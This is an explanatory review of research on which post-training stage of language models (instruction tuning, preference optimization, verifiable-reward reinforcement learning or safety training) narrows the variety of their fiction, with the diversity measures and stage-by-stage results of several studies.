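# Which Training Stage Narrows a Language Model's Creative Range: Instruction Tuning, Preference Optimization or Safety Training

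## The training stages and how creative range is measured

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into a chat assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training makes the model more useful but also makes its writing more uniform, which matters most where no single answer is right, as in fiction and poetry. Researchers disagree about which of the several stages of post-training causes this uniformity.

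Chat models tend to write similar stories when given a short, open request. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent "Write a story" and four close variants 1,000 times each to four chat models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 percent contained a lighthouse, 48 percent a keeper, and more than a quarter a character called Elias. Over half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In a typical story by Google's Gemini, Elias has spent forty years in a lighthouse that signals to the stars and burns a piece of captured nebula instead of oil. The details are fairly inventive, but half of the other stories also feature a lighthouse. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that model-written stories resemble one another in their narratives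 more than human-written stories do.

A base model may not answer the same request with a story, because it is trained to continue documents. It may continue "Write a story" as if it were the first line of a school worksheet, a forum post or a list of further exercises. When the prompt does lead a base model into fiction, the stories vary. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. By a measure explained below, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished assistants.

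### From base model to assistant

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for post-training, sets out the usual order of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at the end of a stage, and a lineage is a sequence of checkpoints from one base model under one recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) follows the same order and provides the data for every stage, so readers can see what each stage consists of in practice. It includes a Think lineage, whose models write out their reasoning before answering; an Instruct lineage, whose models answer directly; and a set of RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

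In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, now from example prompts with example answers. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of the example answer. This shifts probability toward the example and away from other continuations, including stories that would have suited the prompt just as well but are not in the data. How much creative range survives therefore depends heavily on how varied the examples are. The smaller Think model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 2.27 million examples, a third of them from a single group of mathematics problems. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the answers. The data has no fiction category, and stories enter mostly through WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations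 with ChatGPT.

Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons instead of examples. Each comparison has a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is better. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer human raters would choose. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, weighted by β, discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, the checkpoint where this stage began. DPO doesn't use a reward model. Its loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. Neither objective directly rewards variety, and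 there are several mathematical arguments that both reduce it.

For the 200,000 preference pairs in Olmo 3's Think lineage, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, without anyone comparing the two texts. The Instruct lineage adds pairs that a GPT model judged. If stories become more alike at this stage, human raters' taste can be responsible only indirectly, through the models that wrote or judged the answers.

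Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each result with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training raises the probability of the answers that passed. The reward depends only on the result, so the model gets no extra reward for reaching the right answer in different ways. Olmo 3's version has no KL penalty and skips any group of answers that all received the same reward, because such a group doesn't show which answers to favor. A program can't check a story this way, but Olmo 3 also trains on open-ended chat at this stage, using another language model to grade the answers. Its roughly 100,000 prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

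### Where harmlessness training fits

Developers usually do safety training within these stages rather than as a separate one, by adding data that teaches the model to refuse or soften harmful content. They collect harmful requests, often with harmless ones that look similar, and pair each with a suitable answer, which may be a refusal, a cautious reply, or plain help if the request was harmless. They add these pairs to the SFT data. They also add more prompts of the same kind to the preference data, where the safer answer is meant to be the preferred one. This harmlessness training uses the same losses as the rest of each stage.

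Three collections of safety prompts account for 89,642 of the 7-billion-parameter Think model's SFT examples, or about 4 percent, and 11,881 of its 200,000 preference prompts, or about 6 percent. Because both stages include safety data, there is no checkpoint from just before or just after harmlessness training. Answer style does not distinguish the safety examples either, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies to both the safety prompts and the ordinary chat prompts.

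Isolating the effect of safety training would take two models whose training differs only in the safety data. Ettinger and colleagues made such a comparison while choosing their data mixture. They trained one model on a small baseline set and another on the same set plus safety examples, then scored both on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. None of these benchmarks measures variety. Safety training is the hardest of the three stages to test because it has no checkpoint of its own, unlike instruction tuning and preference optimization, and is recorded only as a share of the training data.

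### What creative range means

Creative range has two levels. Within-prompt diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ from one another, and across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. The two can vary independently. A model that has one fixed story for each of a hundred prompts, and repeats it word for word on request, has no within-prompt diversity, although the hundred stories may have little in common. A model that ignores its prompt and always draws on the same twenty plots has some variety within each prompt, but no more across all of them.

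Stories can also differ in content, style or emotion, and *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the three separately. For content, it computes how far the subject moves from each sentence to the next and how evenly, so a story that lingers and then jumps scores higher than one that advances at a steady pace. For emotion, a classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, and the paper tracks the shares of conflict, of surprise and curiosity, and of neutral sentences. For style, it compares whole stories by features meant to be independent of subject matter. Only the style measure compares stories with each other. The content measure describes movement within a single story, so a model could in principle score high on it even if all its stories moved in the same way.

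### The main measures

The oldest measure in common use is n-gram diversity, which *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines as the number of distinct runs of n words divided by the total number of such runs. "The keeper lit the lamp and the keeper slept" contains eight two-word runs, of which "the keeper" occurs twice, so the score is 7/8. Longer texts tend to score lower because they repeat common phrases more often. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of distinct runs by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary. With T runs and a vocabulary of size V, the expected number is V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T).

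Variety in wording does not reliably indicate variety in content. In the Think lineage, the corrected n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 at the end of training, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repetitive passages in the base model's text may partly explain its low n-gram score. Still, a study could report that variety in the same stories rose or fell, depending on whether it measures wording or meaning.

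That comparison uses mean embedding distance to measure how much the stories differ in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, so one minus the cosine measures their distance. The score is the average distance over all 120 pairs of the sixteen stories. It is 0 if the stories are identical and near 1 if they have nothing in common.

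A third approach measures how much outputs contradict each other. A classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average the result over both directions and all pairs, and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means the outputs imply each other, a score near 1 means they are logically unconnected, and a score above 1 means they tend to conflict. This measure suits questions of opinion better than fiction, because two stories about different people neither imply nor contradict each other. When a model's answers do conflict, the score cannot distinguish a real range of views from inconsistency.

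The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology, estimates how many effectively different texts a set contains. It ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, the size of the set. To compute it, one fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair of texts, using 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and divides the table by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

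If two of three stories are identical and the third is unrelated, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). After division by three, the block for the identical pair has the eigenvalues 2/3 and 0, and the third story contributes 1/3. The entropy is (2/3)(0.405) + (1/3)(1.099) ≈ 0.637, and exp(0.637) ≈ 1.89, so the set holds about 1.9 effectively different stories. The figure is a little under two because the two kinds are not equally common. With ninety copies of one story and ten of another, it falls to 1.38.

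Average distance rises more slowly as variety grows. In a large sample divided evenly into completely unrelated groups, it is about 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, while the Vendi score doubles each time. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the score in a family of measures that describe the whole distribution of a data set, most of which can be read as an effective number of distinct items. The score's meaning depends on how one defines similarity. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compute a lexical version from n-gram counts and a semantic version from embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a Vendi score does not independently confirm the mean distance if both use the same embeddings. The score also cannot exceed the number of samples, so a score from 16 stories is not directly comparable with one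 from 50.

### Why it is hard to blame one stage

The stages run in sequence, so a later stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages left. In Olmo 3, averaged over 15 tasks, DPO removed 23 percent of the base model's semantic diversity in the Instruct lineage but 4 percent in the Think lineage, where SFT had already removed 62 percent. A small drop at a late stage is therefore weak evidence that the method itself has little effect on diversity. Lineages can also share earlier training, as in Olmo 3, where the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model.

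Base models and chat models also need different prompts. A chat model expects a chat template, the special tokens and role labels that mark a text as a conversation, whereas a base model needs the beginning of a document. When Peeperkorn and colleagues asked base models for stories by plain text completion, the models often produced repetitive strings or something other than a story. So they gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, and sampled 50 openings for each writing prompt. This keeps the comparison fair, but the openings add some human variety. They also gave the finished chat models both kinds of prompt to estimate how much of the gap between base and chat models comes from the template. Li and colleagues showed each model between 40 and 90 percent of a human story and had it write the rest. Their base model received the raw text, while the later checkpoints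 received an instruction inside a chat template, so they attribute the change from base to SFT to training and the different prompt together. The prompt format stays the same in the later steps, from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR.

Most of these measures rate unrelated gibberish as very diverse, so a base model can appear to lose range when training merely stops it from rambling. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using their score together with a measure of quality. For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers can discard the wrong ones and measure the rest. When Karouzos and colleagues did this, 83 percent of the diversity loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10 percent remained on one coding test. Fiction has no correct answers to filter by, so readers or another model must judge its quality. Temperature, the sampling setting that controls how often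 a model picks less probable tokens, also complicates comparisons because it affects both coherence and variety. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0.

Comparing training stages requires intermediate checkpoints, which few developers release. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose developers publish the final version, from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the data and the intermediate stages. Hamilton and Mimno could sample the finished versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, but nobody outside the companies that make them can test versions from partway through post-training. The stage-by-stage evidence comes largely from OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and it applies to commercial assistants only to the extent that their training resembles OLMo's.

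There are three competing explanations for the narrowing. The first is that the training objectives themselves reduce entropy, because they concentrate probability on a few high-scoring answers even when many others are as good. The second is typicality bias in the preference data, meaning that raters tend to choose the more familiar of two equally good texts and training amplifies this tendency. The third is that post-training teaches the model to play one character, a helpful and even-tempered assistant, and its stories are alike because it writes them all as that character.

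## Comparisons of base models with finished chat models

Many studies of creative range compare only a base model and a finished chat model. This comparison can support the claim that chat models vary less than base models, but discussions of these studies often conflate that claim with two others: that chat models vary less than people, and that one particular training stage is responsible. Comparing chat models with people also requires human answers to the same prompts. Identifying the responsible stage requires checkpoints from before and after it, and researchers without them have sometimes guessed which stage it was.

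### The correction to "Mysteries of mode collapse"

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher writing as janus, helped to popularize the term "mode collapse" for language models. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, and often gave its next token a probability above 99 percent, while davinci's replies varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. The range of fiction also narrowed. Given the opening of a 4chan-style story about a lawyer acting for a Google chatbot, text-davinci-002 kept ending it early by having the narrator leave.

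A lower effective temperature could not explain this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before the model stopped giving the stock answer. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue from there, the model often returned to the same closing sentence. The post calls such endpoints attractors.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and the post now opens with a correction. In it, janus recalls discussing the model's behavior with dozens of people over several months, none of whom questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model outputs,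 and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-002 also probably came from code-davinci-002, not the base model it was compared with, according to a footnote to the post.

The correction does not rule out human raters as a cause of the narrowing. If people scored the outputs that OpenAI fine-tuned on, their taste could have shaped the model without any reinforcement learning. The correction also does not rule out RLHF as a cause in other models. The post relates an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that OpenAI accidentally overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered every piece of fiction it received to a wedding party.

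The March 2023 follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* added text-davinci-003 to the comparison. The preference for 97 appeared in the fine-tuned model (text-davinci-002) but not in the RLHF model (text-davinci-003), and across four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the other two models'. A character also left in six of the older davinci's ten continuations of the lawyer story, although the temperature was only 0.3. For verse, however, a commenter who had generated many poems reported more variety from text-davinci-002, which readily changed subject and form, than from text-davinci-003, which wrote greeting-card poetry whatever the request.

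Both reports could be right. As the commenter pointed out, a model may have many possible wordings at every step and still reach the same ending, as with the wedding parties. Next-token entropy would then stay high while the stories converged. OpenAI had published too little about how it trained either model for outsiders to settle the question.

### Four-line poems from Llama 3.1

Unlike the comparison of OpenAI's models, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) kept the base model fixed. It compared the 70-billion-parameter base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 with two chat models built on it: Meta's Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full, the final product of the Tulu 3 recipe. West and Potts asked each model for a four-line poem on a topic from a list of everyday topics generated by GPT-4. They gave no examples and sampled until they had 20 poems of the right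 length. The chat models received the request in a chat template, while the base model received plain text, in which the request sometimes read more like the context for a poem than a command.

Human raters judged the poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, West and Potts drew five poems at random from each model, fifteen in all. Raters saw two poems at a time and compared them on a single quality, either originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A statistical model turned the 60 comparisons for each topic and quality into a ranking.

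The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the three models had been equally likely to win, it would have won all four about once in 81 tries. It won none of the contests for pleasantness, and the chat models won two each. For preference, Tulu-Full won twice and the other two models won once each, and the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Its winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within."

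Raters' preferences correlated more with pleasantness (mean rank correlation 0.34) than with originality (−0.08). West and Potts suggest this may be why chat models write pleasant, predictable verse, since developers often train on such preferences. They did not test the idea by training a model.

No rater judged how alike one model's poems were, so the originality judgments don't measure variety across poems. The examples in the paper's appendix do show similarities among each chat model's poems. All five of Llama-Instruct's sleep poems begin with "Softly", and all five coffee poems labelled as its contain the words "lifting fog". Seven of Tulu-Full's ten poems begin with "In", while the base model's ten all have different openings. The main text and the appendix disagree about which chat model wrote two of the coffee poems, so the labels for that topic may be wrong, but this doesn't affect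 the base model's wins.

West and Potts also tested Tulu checkpoints from after SFT and after DPO, though not in the poetry contests. The tests covered random numbers and two games in which being predictable is a disadvantage, Rock Paper Scissors and a two-player Hide and Seek. When picking a single random integer, the SFT checkpoint was the least biased of the post-trained models. In the games, the opponent was a program that always chose the best reply based on the model's probability for each move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in Rock Paper Scissors and 71.4 in Hide and Seek.

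| Checkpoint | Rock Paper Scissors, 8B | Rock Paper Scissors, 70B | Hide and Seek, 8B | Hide and Seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning (Tulu-Full) | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

At both model sizes, the largest drop came with SFT in Hide and Seek and with DPO in Rock Paper Scissors. The stage that causes the largest drop can therefore depend on the task, even within one lineage. Choosing a hiding place is also very different from writing a poem, so the game scores cannot replace the missing poetry ratings.

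### Personas, facts and color associations

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, earlier compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Each model invented 100 customers with product reviews, continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, and wrote 100 background stories for the head of a startup. The chat model's customers were more alike. Its texts about Hopper, a computing pioneer, fell into distinct clusters. When Mohammadi altered one of these texts partway through, the chat model returned to its usual text, much as text-davinci-002 had done. In the startup stories, the chat model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens at each step. Both models received the Hopper and startup prompts as plain text, so prompt format cannot explain those results.

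Mohammadi attributes the narrowing to RLHF, but Llama-2-7B-chat had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The study had no checkpoint between the two stages, so its results would look the same if SFT had caused all the narrowing.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to isolating preference optimization, though they studied judgments rather than writing. They asked models which color they associated with each of 199 words, and which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. To simulate a population, they varied the temperature or told the model to answer as a person of a given age, hometown and occupation. On the color task, each simulated person answered twice, and the researchers counted a population as diverse if answers differed more between people than between one person's two answers.

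Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models, but only one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, consisted of a base model and a chat model. The other four each paired an instruction-tuned model with a preference-optimized one, and the preference-optimized models generally gave less diverse answers. That is some evidence that preference optimization reduces diversity, but in three of those four pairs the two models came from different developers, whose instruction data may also have differed. No model's answers were as diverse as people's answers to the same questions.

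### Comparisons with human writers

Similar answers are not necessarily a fault in a model, because people may also answer alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes this objection to a study by Jiang and colleagues that called language models homogeneous. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to their prompts, so they could not show that the models were more uniform than people.

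Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) used human stories in *Echoes in AI*. They gave GPT-4 the first part of Franz Kafka's "Give It Up", in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and generated 100 continuations. In Kafka's story, the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's continuations included this. The policeman sent the man down the second street on the left in 50 of them and the second on the right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

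To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divided each story into short segments, cut the story off after each segment, and had a model write 20 continuations from every cut. GPT-4 then checked whether the continuations contained the events of later segments. If p_ij is the share of continuations from cut j that contain the events of segment i, the segment's score is −Σ λ^j log p_ij / Σ λ^j, summed over all the cuts before it. With λ set to 0.9, earlier cuts get more weight, so a segment scores lowest if the model produces its events after seeing only the opening. In tests on 100 stories, from a Reddit writing forum and from summaries of television episodes, human stories scored well above those of GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The scores also correlated moderately (0.55) with people's ratings of how surprising each segment was.

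This method gives human writers an advantage. A model's story is compared with continuations by the same model, while a human story may score well simply because people write about different things from models, even if people repeat one another just as often. As a partial check, Xu and colleagues scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations. The scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, compared with a gap of more than 6 between LLaMA-3 and human writers. The two models evidently share many plot elements. However, the study did not compare human stories with one another or include a base model.

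*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, by Thennal D K and Hatzel, compares two human stories for each of 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, which left little time for one writer to borrow from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories per prompt. Annotators read a reference story and chose which of two other stories had the more similar narrative.

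When the reference story came from one model and the candidates came from a second model and a human, annotators chose the second model's story 91 percent of the time. When the reference came from a human, they still chose a model's story over another human's 73 percent of the time, although this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories. For a larger test of 53,240 sets, Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of these. This method agreed with the annotators 82 percent of the time. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, the method picked it more than 80 percent of the time for most of the larger models, but only 31 percent of the time for humans.

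A human story was thus usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel propose that the most capable models write something like an average of human narratives, which would produce this result. If human stories lie at an average squared distance d from their center, the average squared distance between two human stories is 2d, but a human story's average squared distance from a story at the center is only d.

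The human stories come from many authors, so a single model is being compared with a whole population of writers. But the difference remains when the models are pooled. With a model's story as the reference, the human candidate won only 9 to 17 percent of the time. Asking for variety helped little. Even when the models had seen all the earlier stories in their group and were told to write something as different as possible, their stories remained closer to one another than to human ones.

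Three of the ten models were successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, from after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT checkpoint's two stories were the least alike of any model's, with the method picking the candidate from the same source 63 percent of the time. Of the three, only its stories became appreciably more varied at higher temperatures. This is evidence that preference optimization reduces variety. However, Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, so their results cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed.

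## Story variety measured after each training stage

Two studies gave the base model and the later checkpoints part of a human story to continue. Both found that preference optimization makes stories less varied and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has little further effect, but they differ on how much SFT contributes. A third study, mostly of writing other than fiction, found the largest loss of variety at SFT.

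### Coverage of human stories

Peeperkorn and colleagues took their prompts from an archive of a Reddit writing forum compiled before language models were widely used, so people had written all the stories. They kept 53 prompts with at least 50 usable replies each, for a total of 2,650 human stories. They then generated 50 stories per prompt with every checkpoint of two 7-billion-parameter model lineages, OLMo and OLMo 2. Each story was up to 500 tokens long and started from a different 20-token human opening.

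They computed Vendi scores separately for each prompt, but computed recall and MAUVE over all 53 prompts together because those two measures need larger samples. Recall and MAUVE both compare the model's stories with the human ones.

Recall is the share of human stories that lie within the region covered by the model's stories. Each story is a point, given by its embedding. Each model story is the center of a sphere that reaches its third-nearest neighbor among the model's other stories. A human story counts as covered if it lies inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of the model's stories that lie inside spheres constructed the same way around human stories.

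A model that wrote one fixed story for each prompt would have a recall near zero, because the spheres around identical copies would have no radius. A story's nearest neighbors are usually other answers to the same prompt, so recall depends heavily on within-prompt diversity even though it pools all the prompts. Rambling can inflate recall, because a text far from all the others gets a large sphere, which may cover human stories that the text doesn't resemble.

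MAUVE groups the human and model stories into clusters of similar embeddings and compares the share of each set that falls into each cluster. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is large when outcomes that are common in one distribution are rare in the other. The score is high when the shares match. A low score can mean that the model's stories are too alike and fall into only a few clusters, or that many are badly written and fall into clusters of broken text that contain no human stories.

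Vendi scores fell after both SFT and DPO. On MAUVE and recall, DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT, while RLVR changed little. The steeper drop at DPO, the later stage, is fairly strong evidence that it reduces story variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the drop to training on human preferences. But the DPO stage introduces both a new objective and new data, and comparing checkpoints cannot separate their effects.

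Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared the base and finished versions of the two OLMo models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The finished models had higher precision but lower recall, meaning that their stories more often resembled human stories but covered less of the human range. This fits Thennal D K and Hatzel's suggestion that such models write something like an average of human narratives. The base models' MAUVE scores were high, but Peeperkorn and colleagues note that the Reddit stories could easily have been in the models' training data.

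All of these measures are automatic. Peeperkorn and colleagues did not ask people to judge variety, because a judge would have to read dozens of stories for each prompt and would get tired. Shortening the stories to make the task manageable would change how varied they seem.

### The loss from the chat template

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the finished models with and without the chat template. In the plain version, the writing prompt came first, then the words "The story is as follows:" and the human opening. The chat version replaced those words with the instruction "Write a story" and put everything inside the template.

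All five models wrote less varied stories with the chat version, and these scored lower on quality. The only exception among the tests was lexical variety in Llama 3.1 8B. Peeperkorn and colleagues had expected the drop in variety, since the template is part of the training and plain text constrains the model less. The two versions also differ in their instruction, so the template's special tokens may not account for the whole effect.

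Even when prompted with plain text, every finished model scored well below its base model on all three per-prompt measures, two based on the Vendi score and one on the spread of the embeddings. Both models received the same prompt format, so the remaining gap must come from the changed weights. The chat template reduces variety further whenever someone uses the model as a chat assistant.

### Movement between topics

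Li and colleagues gave the models much longer openings than twenty tokens. Each opening contained at least 40 percent of a story, and they compared the model's ending with the author's. They used 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories that 28 recruited writers produced in guided workshops, and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lineage (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) each wrote five endings from each point where a story was cut off. The long openings fix much of the subject and tone, so Li and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on the narrowing in free writing.

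The table gives their main results for the *New Yorker* stories. Conflict covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Loss of unevenness relative to human | – | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Conflict, % of sentences | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
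| Surprise and curiosity, % | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral, % | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Style variance across stories, relative to human | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Unevenness of topic movement is the standard deviation of the distances between neighboring sentences, divided by their mean. Three successive distances of 1 give an unevenness of 0, while distances of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4 have the same mean but an unevenness of about 0.3. The final model's stories moved at a more regular pace than the human endings but no more slowly, since their average distance was slightly larger (1.167 against 1.133).

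Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each ending and measured it again. Shuffling lowered the human score by 0.023 but the final model's by only 0.005, which left the two nearly equal. Most of the gap therefore comes from sentence order. Human writers stay with a subject for a while and then leave it abruptly, and the final model does this far less.

In the table, SFT and DPO lower the unevenness by similar amounts, but each stage's share of the drop depends on how much of the story was supplied. With 40 percent supplied, the base model was almost as uneven as the human authors (0.106 against 0.107), and most of the drop came at DPO, which lowered the score from 0.098 to 0.082. With 90 percent supplied, the base model scored 0.075, lower than any later checkpoint, so post-training did not reduce the unevenness.

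Li and colleagues also gave the base model the instruction used for the later checkpoints, as plain text, to control for the change in prompt format between the base model and SFT. The next table compares the stages within each group of stories. Its values differ slightly from those above because Li and colleagues recomputed them on matched stories.

| Stories and measure | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
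|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker*, topic unevenness | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Workshop, topic unevenness | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| StoryStar, topic unevenness | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| *New Yorker*, style variance | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshop, style variance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar, style variance | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

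The instruction did not make the base model's topic movement more regular and, if anything, made it slightly more uneven. Measured from the base model with the instruction, SFT caused the larger loss in all three groups, and all of the loss in the workshop stories. The control leaves out the template's special tokens, so some of the SFT loss may still come from the template.

### When the emotions change

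In the *New Yorker* endings, SFT cut the share of sentences expressing conflict from 46.7 to 10.6 percent, and DPO lowered it only slightly further. Surprise and curiosity fell more at DPO (12.4 points) than at SFT (6.5 points). Neutral sentences rose by 21.8 points at SFT and by another 8.1 at DPO. RLVR changed none of these three shares by more than about two points.

Some emotions faded, but fear and nervousness rose from 2.1 percent of sentences in the base model to 8.6 percent after SFT and 10.2 percent after DPO, compared with 8.0 percent in the human endings. Sadness rose in almost the same way. The final model's characters can still be frightened or bereaved, but they are seldom surprised or angry with one another.

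The order differs in the other two groups. In the workshop stories, surprise and curiosity fell from 32.7 to 16.1 percent at SFT and by only about two more points at DPO. In the StoryStar stories, conflict fell by 1.3 points at SFT and 2.6 at DPO, the reverse of the *New Yorker* pattern. There is no general rule that one stage removes conflict and another removes surprise.

The base model's *New Yorker* endings also look odd. Nearly half of their sentences express conflict, compared with 12 percent in its workshop stories and 10 percent in its StoryStar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are over-represented in web text, but the same pretraining preceded all three results, so it doesn't explain the difference. The *New Yorker* endings also averaged about 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while the human endings averaged 56 sentences of about 16 words. The base model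 may often have stopped following these stories and produced something other than ordinary narrative, especially at the fairly high sampling temperature of 1.2. If so, part of the large change at SFT came from correcting this problem.

Adding the instruction reduced the combined share of conflict and surprise in these endings from 79.0 to 68.9 percent, still far above the 36.5 percent after SFT. It made almost no difference in the other groups. Prompt format therefore explains little of the emotional change.

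The classifier that assigned the emotions is only moderately accurate. When it sorted test sentences into four groups, its choice matched GPT-5.5's label 66 percent of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that errors of this size would shrink the measured gap between human and model endings, not create one. Their calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of error on both, but the tests did not include the models' endings.

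### Differences between stories and between attempts

Li and colleagues measured the style of each ending by averaging the style embeddings of its sentences. The variance across stories is the spread of these averages, relative to the spread for the human endings. The variance within a prefix is the spread among the five endings that one checkpoint wrote from the same cut point.

In the *New Yorker* stories, variance across stories fell mainly at SFT, while variance within a prefix, meaning between repeated attempts at the same story, fell mainly at DPO. Variance across stories dropped from 6.03 to 0.84 times the human level at SFT, then to 0.49 at DPO. Variance within a prefix was 0.83 times the base model's level after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR. A study that used only one of these measures would therefore attribute most of the narrowing to only one of the two stages.

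The evidence about DPO is stronger. The SFT and DPO checkpoints received identical prompts and wrote endings of roughly similar length, so the drop in variance from 0.83 to 0.37 must come from the training. The drop also agrees with the steep fall in recall that Peeperkorn and colleagues found, since recall falls when answers to the same prompt cluster together. The average distance between two attempts rose by 14 percent at SFT, then fell to 0.73 times the base level at DPO. Variance fell slightly at SFT, perhaps because it squares the distances and so gives more weight to a few stray endings.

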